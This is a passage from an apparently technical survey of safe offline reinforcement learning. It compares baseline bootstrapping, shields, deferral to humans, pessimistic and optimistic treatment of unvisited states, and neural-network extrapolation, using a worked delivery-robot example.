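The estimate provably adds a further term to the permitted loss. This term shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows, but no choice of threshold can remove it. Without such a term, one could take an empty dataset, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to match that policy.

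Their helicopter experiments show what the estimate costs. They compared the true baseline with two estimates, one from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions and one from counts. For continuous states, the count includes nearby records with a weight that falls with distance, and it defaults to 1/K when nothing is near. Each cell gives the average score after 3,000 and then 10,000 recorded steps:

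| Baseline | On its own | With SPIBB | With the soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 2.27, 2.27 | 2.85, 3.34 | 2.99, 3.54 |
| Neural estimate | 1.47, 1.88 | 2.29, 2.97 | 2.48, 3.30 |
| Count-based estimate | 1.22, 1.26 | 2.23, 2.75 | 2.66, 3.45 |

With 3,000 steps, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 93 per cent of runs when it could copy that baseline, but in only 58 and 51 per cent when it had to copy an estimate. Copying an estimate was still far better than using a standard deep Q-network, which copies nothing and averaged −0.77. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the uniform default from the effect of pooling nearby states, so we can't tell from the count-based scores how much harm the default did.

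### When the baseline is dangerous

SPIBB compares the new policy only with the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) argue in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this gives no protection if the baseline is unsafe, because SPIBB will reproduce the baseline's dangerous actions wherever data are scarce. They add a shield, a filter that removes actions before the learning algorithm can choose them.

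To build the shield, the designer supplies a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The algorithm uses the log to estimate a range for each transition probability, which is wide where there are few records. For each action, it calculates the worst-case chance, within these ranges, of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. If that chance is too low, it removes the action and divides the baseline's probability for it equally among the remaining actions.

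A map showing that a left turn from the courtyard leads to the steps would be enough for the shield to remove that turn from the delivery robot's options, even though the log contains no record of it. A robot with only an estimated baseline would then go ahead or wait with equal probability, for an expected return of about 6.4 instead of −6.2.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four test problems and estimated the baselines from the data. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On the largest problem, a maze with two roaming ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield beat the average run without it at every dataset size. Part of this advantage must come from the map, which plain SPIBB doesn't use.

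### Handing the decision back

A doctor can make the next decision without being able to write down a formula for all their decisions. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in its algorithm, Decision Points RL. The algorithm recommends an action only if the log contains at least m tries of it in that state and its estimated value is no lower than the behaviour policy's average there. If no action qualifies, the algorithm returns "defer", and whoever was in charge before decides. It therefore never has to estimate the behaviour policy, and it always defers in an unvisited state.

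At the junction it would turn left every time. Going ahead is worse than the average of 5.2, and waiting has too few tries.

The bound on its loss depends on the number of well-sampled pairs, not the total number of states, so adding unvisited states doesn't loosen it. On the 25-state grid with m = 20 and δ = 0.1, the bound is at most about 12, compared with 126 for SPIBB. That is still far more than the 0.4 the baseline earns.

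Sharma and colleagues also show why penalising every path into rarely recorded states can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the best first action leads to a "forest" of good states, each rare in the data. The log has too little data on any single state there, but it records many tries of the first action, and they turned out well. An agent can rely on those results if it takes that action and then follows the policy that gathered the data. A method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step misses the best action.

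The approach was very cautious when Sharma and colleagues applied it to real data from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. They required at least 50 similar records before the algorithm could recommend an action, and it deferred more than 95 per cent of the time. It was also the only method they tested with a higher estimated value than the physicians' own decisions, although that estimate came from old records and not from treating patients. An algorithm that defers this often serves as an adviser to the physician, and it makes few enough suggestions that somebody can check them all.

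### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Before an agent can fall back on a baseline policy or a person, it has to detect that its data doesn't cover the current state. This is trivial when the agent keeps a table of how often each state was recorded, because the count is zero, but when states are continuous readings, the agent has to estimate how far the current state is from the recorded ones.

Laroche and colleagues give each recorded try of an action a weight of one minus its distance from the current state, or zero if the distance is more than one. Records at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 then count as 1.3 tries. Decision Points RL counts the records within a fixed radius. (Some neural networks instead learn to abstain as one of their possible outputs.)

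All such measures depend on a suitable definition of distance. The corridor and the courtyard may be two metres apart, on either side of a door, and a robot that measures distance in metres would count its corridor records as evidence about the courtyard. Laroche and colleagues chose the helicopter partly because ordinary distance makes sense there. Simão and colleagues regard the lack of a reliable uncertainty estimate as the main limitation of SPIBB methods. Existing estimates were designed to encourage exploration, where an occasional error does little harm, but a safety method has to catch every unfamiliar case.

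### How often an agent has to ask

A person who can answer questions does the same job as a baseline program, but each answer takes that person's time. Unlike the expert in DAgger, who helps during training, this person has to be available while the agent is operating.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how few questions an agent can ask when a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over all T steps is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

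They assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. If the agent applies the mentor's answer for one input to another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. Even so, they prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

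The proof divides the range of inputs into sections. In each section, either of two actions can be the safe one, regardless of which is safe in the other sections. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through all million steps is roughly 1 in 77,000.

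The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent usually follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and it always asks before taking an action that the mentor has not already chosen for a nearby input. This last rule limits the harm each mistake can do.

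As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero, but slowly if the input has many dimensions. For n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps these come to:

| Dimensions of the input | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

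These are upper bounds for the hardest cases, and real tasks may need far fewer questions. They still suggest that an agent with rich inputs would need close supervision for a very long time.

The regret also measures the agent only against its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. A person may be as new to the situation as the agent is, and would then also be guessing.

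### Late help and unsafe stops

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor answers within the same step. They also judge the agent by its performance on the inputs it gets, not by whether its actions led to worse inputs. They leave open the case where some actions permanently close off parts of the environment and the agent has only one attempt.

Asking a person is worth less the longer the answer takes. Suppose the delivery robot stops in the courtyard and calls the installer, who tells it to go ahead after k waits. Each wait gives a reward of −1 and discounts later rewards by a tenth, so the return is 18 × 0.9^k − 10. That is 8 if the installer answers immediately and 0.6 after five waits. Calling the installer beats choosing at random if the answer comes within 14 waits.

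This assumes the robot is safe while it stands still. If each wait instead carries a 10 per cent chance that a passing cart knocks it down the steps, the return is 3.6 after one wait, about 0 after two and −7.2 after five. The return from choosing at random also falls, to −6.8, because it sometimes involves waiting. The robot should now call only if it expects an answer within four waits.

A car in fast traffic may need a response sooner than any person can react. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres first. Braking to a halt in the lane is also dangerous. Pulling over would be safer than waiting for the driver or stopping in the lane, but the car would have to steer itself through the situation it failed to recognise.

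## The case for avoiding unvisited states, and the case for exploring them

A car that can't wait for its driver would have done better to stay out of the unfamiliar situation. An agent can aim for this by counting a lack of data against an action. It can also count a lack of data in the action's favour, because trying the action is how it gets data. The two approaches use the same formula with opposite signs:

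score = estimated value ± c/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in its current state, and c sets how much uncertainty matters. Pessimistic agents subtract the second term and optimistic agents add it.

At the junction from the SPIBB example, c = 20 gives these scores:

| Action | Tries | Estimate | c/√n | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
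| Go ahead | 25 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Turn left | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Wait | 4 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 19 |

The pessimistic agent turns left and the optimistic one waits. Suppose the four recorded waits were lucky and waiting is really worth 0. The optimistic agent waits on its next five visits and loses 6 points each time, or 30 in all. Those visits lower the average for waiting to 4 and the score for waiting to 10.7, below the 11 for turning left, so it then switches. If waiting really is worth 9, the pessimistic agent loses 3 points on every visit and never finds out, because it never waits. Its loss reaches 30 points after ten visits and keeps growing.

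The optimistic agent recovers only because it keeps learning. If its designers freeze the scores at deployment, it waits at the junction for ever.

### Lower confidence bounds

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, score each action by subtracting a penalty from its estimated value. They choose the penalty so that the true value probably lies above the score, so the score is a lower confidence bound. With a single state, K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is √(log(2K/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of times the action appears in the data and δ is the allowed probability of error.

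Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and ten others each give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The log contains 1,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 on its only try. An agent that picks the action with the highest average reward would then switch to such an action and halve its expected reward. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 for the first action and 1.64 for each of the others. Subtracting the penalty from the average leaves 0.45 for the first action and −0.64 for any of the others that gave 1, so the agent stays with the first.

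For tasks with many steps, the algorithm subtracts the penalty inside the value update:

Q(s, a) ← average reward − penalty + γ × average value of the next state

A poorly recorded action therefore lowers the value of its own state and of every state that leads there.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also work out how much the agent can lose when each decision is separate and the states arrive at random. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

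√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

for S states and N records. C compares how often the best policy needs a state-action pair with how often the log contains it, taking the worst case over all pairs. It equals 1 when an expert produced the log, and the first term then vanishes. The second term is there because of missing mass, since in some states the log may never show the best action. For such a state, they write, there is "absolutely no basis" for working out which action is right. They prove that no other algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

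### A state with no way out

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, apply pessimism to an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the log to predict the next state.
2. Mark a state-action pair as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays for ever and receives −κ at each step.
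4. Find the best policy in the changed model.

Suppose the delivery robot's mail room has another door that opens into a one-way service passage with two sections. The installer once drove the robot through the first section and into the second, then switched it off and carried it out. The log therefore contains no attempt to move forward from the second section and no data about the room beyond it.

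The usual route to the desk is worth 6.2. But a network wrongly predicts a return of 15 for going ahead from the second section, which makes the passage look better. With κ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.9, HALT is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, the same as a fall down the steps. The planner then updates all the values in repeated sweeps:

| Sweeps completed | Go ahead from second section | Go ahead from first section | Enter passage from mail room |
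|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12.5 | 10.25 |
| 1 | −19 | 12.5 | 10.25 |
| 2 | −19 | −18.1 | 10.25 |
| 3 | −19 | −18.1 | −17.3 |

The penalty moves back one state per sweep. After three sweeps it reaches the mail room, and the robot takes the usual route. This matters in a one-way passage, where a robot that detected the danger only in the second section could not turn back.

MOReL can still use some states that are missing from the log, because it treats a state as known if its networks make similar predictions for it.

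Pessimism reduces return only slightly when the best policy keeps to familiar states and actions for a long time. Kidambi and colleagues bound this loss by 2R/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γ^T, where each reward lies between −R and R, and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.1 if that happens at step 50. At step 5 it is about 11.8, a weak guarantee because returns range from −10 to 10, so no loss can exceed 20.

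MOReL had the best average score on 12 of 20 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, and the next-best method had the best score on 5. The researchers also tested a planner that relied on the learned model everywhere. At first it did about as well as some earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots it could get much worse after a few hundred more training steps, while MOReL improved steadily on the same data. The planner apparently got worse because its policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

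Avoiding unvisited states can't make up for poor training data. MOReL, which takes this approach, scored 3,642 on a simulated hopping robot when a partly trained policy gathered the data, but only 2,354 when a random policy did. On a four-legged robot, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001, respectively.

The value of the final state has to suit the task. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined trip at an unknown state-action pair and gives zero reward from then on, whereas MOReL often uses a large negative reward. Zero discourages an agent only if the known alternatives are worth more than zero. If the delivery robot's known options were all worth −5, it would prefer an unknown pair that ended the trip at zero.

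### No help once the agent is there

All three actions in the courtyard have a count of zero, so they carry the same penalty. The single-state rule from Rashidinejad and colleagues would give each an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. Their algorithm for longer tasks leaves all three at the starting value of 0. These penalties could have kept the robot out of the courtyard, but once it is there, they don't help it choose an action.

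MOReL can do slightly better because Kidambi and colleagues assume that the designer knows the reward for every action. Going ahead and waiting would each be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, and turning left would be worth −20 − 18 = −38. The robot would avoid the steps but have no reason to prefer going ahead to waiting. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version that also learns the rewards from data. If that version gave all untried actions the same default reward, the robot would no longer have a reason to avoid the steps.

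Careful planning can't guarantee that the agent never gets there, since chance can still carry it outside its data.

### Getting back to familiar states

Some researchers therefore train the agent to return to states its training data covers. For example, when a walking robot is pushed, its exact posture may be missing from the data, but the data includes similar postures and the ones that followed them. If the robot learns to choose actions that bring it to one of those later postures, it regains its balance and can continue with its ordinary policy.

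*Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of this kind. State Deviation Correction trains the policy so that its actions lead to the same states as the behaviour policy's actions did. Out-of-sample Situation Recovery does this with a network that infers which action leads from one given state to another, so it doesn't have to predict the whole next state.

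Jiang and colleagues object that both methods copy recorded outcomes, good or bad. If a clumsy controller produced the log, the agent learns to return to clumsy positions. Their method allows any action, even an untried one, that leads to a state the data cover, and then prefers outcomes with higher value. They report that it worked well with poor data on simulated robots and mazes. *RAD* (2025) also takes quality into account. It searches the log for nearby states that belong to successful trips, makes one of them the target, and plans a path there.

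All these methods depend on a rough prediction of what an action will do in the unfamiliar state. For a robot that is leaning a little too far forward, the recorded postures are a reasonable guide. The effects of actions are harder to predict in the courtyard, because a turn that is harmless in one place can cause a fall in another.

### Optimism in the face of ignorance

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, as MOReL does, but treats the unknown pairs in nearly the opposite way. It assumes that each one brings the highest possible reward forever. Once the agent has tried a pair a set number of times, the pair becomes known and the agent uses what it has observed.

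The delivery robot's highest reward is 10, so an unknown action is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Entering the service passage is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 100) = 79.1, so the robot goes in at the first opportunity.

In the courtyard, the robot initially estimates that all three actions are worth 100. Suppose one try is enough to make an action known. If the robot waits, its estimate for waiting falls to −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, and it tries something else. If it goes ahead, it reaches the lobby, but the left turn still looks worth 100, so the robot will return to the courtyard on a later trip to try it.

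The tie is therefore harmless in itself, because the agent soon learns how the actions differ. But it learns this by falling down the steps once, or 20 times if the designer requires 20 tries.

Optimistic starting values produce similar behaviour more simply. If every entry in the courtyard row starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, waiting once lowers the entry for that action to 9, and the robot then tries one of the other two actions. This method works only if the robot keeps learning as it acts. The zeros in the delivery robot's first table also acted as optimistic values, but the robot was learning from a fixed log, so nothing could correct them.

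### One exit, three actions

Suppose an agent is in a room it has never seen. One of three actions opens the exit and the other two do nothing. Nothing in the agent's training data indicates which action opens the exit.

| Rule | Average number of tries | Chance of getting out within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 1 if right, but fails for ever with probability 2/3 | 33% |
| Uniform choice, no memory | 3 | 70% |
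| Each action once, with memory | 2 | 100% |

A policy with a fixed guess keeps repeating a wrong one, because the room looks the same after a failure. Choosing uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/3 on each try, so it takes three tries on average. An agent that remembers its failures is equally likely to succeed on the first, second or third try, so it takes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 tries on average.

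If the agent returns to the same room 100 times, remembering across visits helps even more. It then needs about 101 tries in all, compared with 200 if it remembers only the current visit and 300 if it has no memory.

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) tested agents on photographs of clothing. The agent had to name the item in each photograph and lost a point for every wrong answer, but it could keep guessing. A standard deep Q-network learned to give one answer per photograph and, if that answer was wrong, repeated it until the episode ended. A version that guessed at random after the first failure did better on new photographs, and so did one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three had performed equally well in training.

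### Uncertainty as a hidden part of the state

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues explain the result with what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome. The agent can see the whole exit room, but its data fit three possible rooms equally well, one for each action that might open the exit, so it can't tell which of them it is in.

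The researchers model the agent's uncertainty about its environment as a hypothetical game. Each episode takes place in one environment, drawn from all those consistent with the data according to their probabilities, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. If the agent's beliefs before seeing the data were sound, its average score in this game equals its expected score after training.

In general, the best policy for such a game needs memory, because each failure rules out some of the possible environments. Among policies without memory, the best is usually random, but not necessarily uniform. For the clothing test, it chooses each answer in proportion to the square root of that answer's probability. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The best memoryless policy then chooses them 51, 36 and 13 per cent of the time and takes 2.45 tries on average. Choosing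 uniformly takes 3, as does choosing in proportion to the probabilities. A policy with memory can try the answers from most to least likely, which takes 1.4.

This justifies random choice better than the 1/K guarantee does, but only where the agent is uncertain. An agent that acts at random on one step in ten would complete a familiar 50-step route without a random step about 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers prove that an agent can perform arbitrarily badly if it adds the same kind of randomness everywhere.

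Their own algorithm acts more randomly when the policies it trains disagree. It trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, takes the highest probability that any of them gives each action, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two policies both give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the combined policy does the same. If one of them instead gives "left" 0.1 and "right" 0.9, the combined policy chooses each action half the time. When trained on 200 levels of each of four video games, the algorithm beat a standard one on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth.

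A later algorithm, described in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022), adds memory. It trains several value networks on a fixed dataset and gives them equal weight at the start of an episode. After each action, a network loses weight if its prediction fits the result badly. In the exit room, if three networks each gave the highest value to a different action and one of those actions failed, weight would shift to the other two networks.

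One test used a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a picture indicating the unlocked one. A pessimistic policy that misread the picture kept trying the same locked door. The adaptive policy often got out even when only one of its networks had read the picture correctly. After training on 200 mazes, the adaptive policy succeeded in new mazes 31 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the pessimistic policy. After training on 1,000, the figures were 79 and 75 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. The gains were small on standard simulated-robot datasets, and the researchers suggest this is because those datasets seldom leave the agent several distinct possibilities to choose between.

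### When one wrong action is fatal

Now suppose that one of the two wrong actions in the exit room destroys the agent, and the other still does nothing:

| Rule | Escapes | Destroyed | Stuck for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Uniform choice, no memory | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each action once, with memory | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Memory no longer improves the chance of escape. An agent that chooses uniformly keeps going until it hits either the exit or the fatal action, which are equally likely, so it escapes half the time. An agent with memory also escapes half the time, because the exit is as likely to come before the fatal action as after it in the order it tries them. The agent with memory only finishes slightly sooner, after an average of 1.33 tries instead of 1.5. If both wrong actions were fatal, every rule that acts would have a one-in-three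 chance of escape.

Whether the agent should act depends on how much worse destruction is than being stuck. If escape is worth 10, being stuck −10 and destruction −D, then trying the actions is worth (10 − D)/2 on average, ignoring the time taken. That is better than being stuck as long as D is below 30. The agent should therefore try when D = 20 and stay put when D = 200, as with the robot in the courtyard. The risk compounds, so an agent that has to get through five such rooms in a row survives about 3 per cent of the time.

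The case for exploring unvisited states is strongest when the agent can both undo its mistakes and use what it learns, and the case for avoiding them is strongest when either is impossible.

### Whether the agent can learn after deployment

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a task where an agent chooses between two actions 100 times. The dataset covers one action well, which earns a point half the time, but never includes the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always takes the familiar action. Without the penalty, it learns to try the unfamiliar one for a while and then settle on whichever is better.

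Suppose an agent has 100 choices to make and knows an action that earns a point 50 per cent of the time. It tries an unfamiliar action ten times, then correctly picks the better of the two for the remaining choices. If the unfamiliar action earns a point 30 per cent of the time, the agent averages 0.48 points per choice instead of 0.50. If it earns a point 90 per cent of the time, the agent averages 0.90. A brief trial can lose only a small, fixed number of points, while the possible gain grows with the number of choices still to come.

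The researchers then built a full algorithm on this principle and ran it on 33 datasets. Overall it did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set a new best result on 7 of them. Among the more realistic tasks, its advantage was clearest where the recorded behaviour was poor. A pessimistic agent can't do much better than its data. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025) similarly argue in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that penalising all unfamiliar actions alike also suppresses the good ones.

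Ni and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that can still change. It needs to remember what has happened since deployment, explore enough to keep trying uncertain actions, and correct itself when an action fails. Exploration matters because an agent can't learn from actions it never takes. If training has reduced an action's probability in a state to 0.001, the agent tries it about once in 1,000 visits to that state, compared with once in ten at a probability of 0.1.

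Ni and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that agents need pessimism because they tend to overrate untried actions. Ni and colleagues reply that planning many steps ahead in a learned model can also limit this overrating, though they accept that moderate pessimism may still be necessary. The second is that offline training should just provide a good starting point and leave adaptation to later learning. They say this is reasonable when further experience is plentiful, but that when it is scarce, a policy that starts out too narrow may never recover the actions it has discarded. They also concede that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after deployment, so there is little direct evidence for their proposal on large tasks.

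Studies of agents that continue learning after offline training partially support the case for exploring. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the constraints that make offline learning stable often limit later exploration. De Lara and Shkurti (2026) found in *SMAC* that such agents often get worse as soon as they start learning from new experience, even when the original dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy from. Their method avoided this initial drop on all six tasks they tested. On four of them, it reduced the total reward lost during further learning by 34 to 58 per cent compared with the best alternative.

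However, that method is also pessimistic. Its value estimates rise as actions get closer to recorded ones, whereas other methods lower the estimates for all untried actions by a similar amount. The result therefore supports designing a better penalty at least as much as removing the penalty.

Many deployed systems can't change their policy often. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, note that a recommendation system may collect millions of records in minutes, but installing a new policy often takes weeks. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose average loss per step eventually vanishes must change its policy a number of times proportional to the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length. That product is 6,000 for 100 states, three actions and 20 steps.

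An agent with memory partly avoids this limit, because a fixed policy can respond differently after a failure. The agent in the exit room only needs to remember two failed actions. But if it loses that memory when the episode ends, it has to learn the same lesson again on its next visit.

### Whether mistakes can be undone

The experiments provide much less evidence about irreversible mistakes, because they test exploration under the conditions that favour it most. In the locked-door and clothing tests, a wrong action only wastes time. In the two-action test, a bad choice loses the agent at most one point, and the agent can switch on the next turn.

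The simulated walking robots are a harder test, since one bad movement can make them fall over. MOReL's advantage over the planner that relied on its model everywhere was clearest on these robots. Yet the algorithm of Ni, Derman and colleagues also did well on datasets of this kind without a penalty. It stops each imagined trip when its model becomes too uncertain, so it too avoids relying on predictions far from the data, but it doesn't treat unfamiliar states as bad.

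An agent that maximises its average value over possible environments can also be cautious if disasters carry enough weight in the average. Suppose an untried action is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01. Its average value is 7.9, so the agent prefers it to a familiar action worth 6.2. If the probability of disaster is 0.02, the average drops to 5.8 and the agent chooses the familiar action. A strictly pessimistic agent would choose the familiar action in both cases.

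The log has no record of the action, so the difference between 1 and 2 per cent has to come from the designer's assumptions or from experience elsewhere. Simulated tests do little to check those assumptions, because a fall in simulation ends only one episode and the next begins with an undamaged robot.

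## Whether neural-network agents choose uniformly in unfamiliar states

The delivery robot's table held zeros for the courtyard because no update ever changed that row. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on other states also affects the scores for actions in the courtyard, and those scores will almost never be exactly equal. The agent could still choose almost uniformly if the scores were nearly equal in every unfamiliar state. Whether they are depends on what networks tend to output for inputs unlike their training data.

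### Drift toward a constant answer

Researchers have generally expected such outputs to be erratic and overconfident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to move toward a single constant. That constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input at all:

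f\* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is.

The constant depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the average label, so labels of 2, 4 and 9 give 5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on 70 per cent cats and 30 per cent dogs would drift toward predicting a 70 per cent chance of cat and a 30 per cent chance of dog. The third loss in the study, Gaussian negative log-likelihood, is for networks that predict both a value and a margin of error. Its constant is the average label, with a margin wide enough to cover the labels' whole spread.

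The researchers used eight datasets: two general collections of photographs (CIFAR10 and ImageNet), pictures of household and office objects, one set each of living and non-living things, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. They trained on one kind of input and tested on another, such as clip art after product photographs, or sketches after photographs. For CIFAR10 and the faces, they corrupted the images. To make the shift larger in the Amazon dataset, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. That may exaggerate the drift there, because networks tend to assign lower confidence to wrong answers.

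To score unfamiliarity, Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, then averaged the probability it assigned to test inputs coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it always can. They acknowledge that the score has a flaw. A test set made up entirely of red cars from the training photographs would score as very unfamiliar, although the network would handle it well.

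As the score rose, the outputs came closer to the constant. This held fairly consistently for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. On CIFAR10, the outputs drift toward uniform probabilities only because the ten classes are equally common in the training data, which makes the constant 10 per cent for each class.

### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, then adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to signals in only a few directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that lie less in those directions than familiar ones do, so their signals shrink as they pass through the later layers.

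Suppose five layers in a row each pass on half as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one. A signal that would have added 6 to the score for "cat" then adds 6/32, or about 0.2, and most of the remaining score comes from the biases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues calculated what the biases near the end of a network would produce with no signal, and the result closely matched the best constant answer.

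The networks that predicted a margin of error gave wider margins for unfamiliar inputs. A simpler explanation, that all outputs shrink toward zero, would also account for a classifier's probabilities evening out, but not for these wider margins.

### Where the pattern breaks

Adversarial inputs, which contain small changes calculated to make a network fail, are one exception. On adversarial images of handwritten digits, the signals grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The network that estimated ages was another exception. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang, Setlur and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

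Outputs can also grow without limit as inputs become more extreme. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a network with piecewise-linear units continues in a straight line beyond its outermost training data. If a robot's scores for two actions rise by 0.5 and 0.3 for every unit of distance from its data, the scores differ by 2 at a distance of 10, and a softmax rule gives the first action a probability of 88 per cent. At a distance of 50, the scores differ by 10 and the probability is above 99.99 per cent.

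These results are compatible, because blurring or rotating a photograph changes its pattern but keeps its pixel values within the usual range. An agent that works from camera images faces conditions closer to those in which Kang, Setlur and colleagues found the drift. An agent that reads raw speeds or forces may receive values far larger than any in its log.

### What drift would mean for an agent

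Kang, Setlur and colleagues left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods for later work, so what follows is inference from their results. Suppose that the robot's log contains 70 per cent "go ahead", 20 per cent "turn left" and 10 per cent "wait", and that the average values of these actions are 4, 6 and 5. If its network drifted all the way to the constant, it would choose as follows in every unfamiliar state:

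| Type of agent | Go ahead | Turn left | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator that samples its action | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Imitator that takes the likeliest action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value network that takes the highest value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value network with a softmax rule | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Uniform choice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An imitation-trained agent that samples its actions would choose uniformly in unfamiliar states only if its training data contained each action equally often. A value network would do so only if all actions had the same average value. If the averages differed and the agent took the highest-valued action, it would take the same action in every unfamiliar state, much as if a designer had deliberately shrunk its value estimates toward a separate average for each action.

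A policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly to increase reward. Its best constant policy is usually to take the one action that gets the most reward on average when used in every state. However, many such agents also receive a bonus for varied actions, which would spread the probabilities out.

If the log doesn't contain an action at all, the network's output for that action depends on its random starting weights and on what it learned about the other actions, because there is no average for the output to move toward.

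### The abstain experiment

Drift toward a constant is useful if the constant leads to a cautious choice. Kang, Setlur and colleagues showed this with a task in which an agent looks at an image and either names its class or abstains. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. If the agent is right with probability p, answering is worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

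In one of the two training methods compared, a network predicted the reward for each option, and the agent took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining always earns 0. If the network's predictions drift toward these averages, the agent will therefore abstain, and the drift doesn't have to be large. For example, a predicted reward of 0.9 for "car" on a clear photograph falls to 0 after moving about a fifth of the way toward −3.5.

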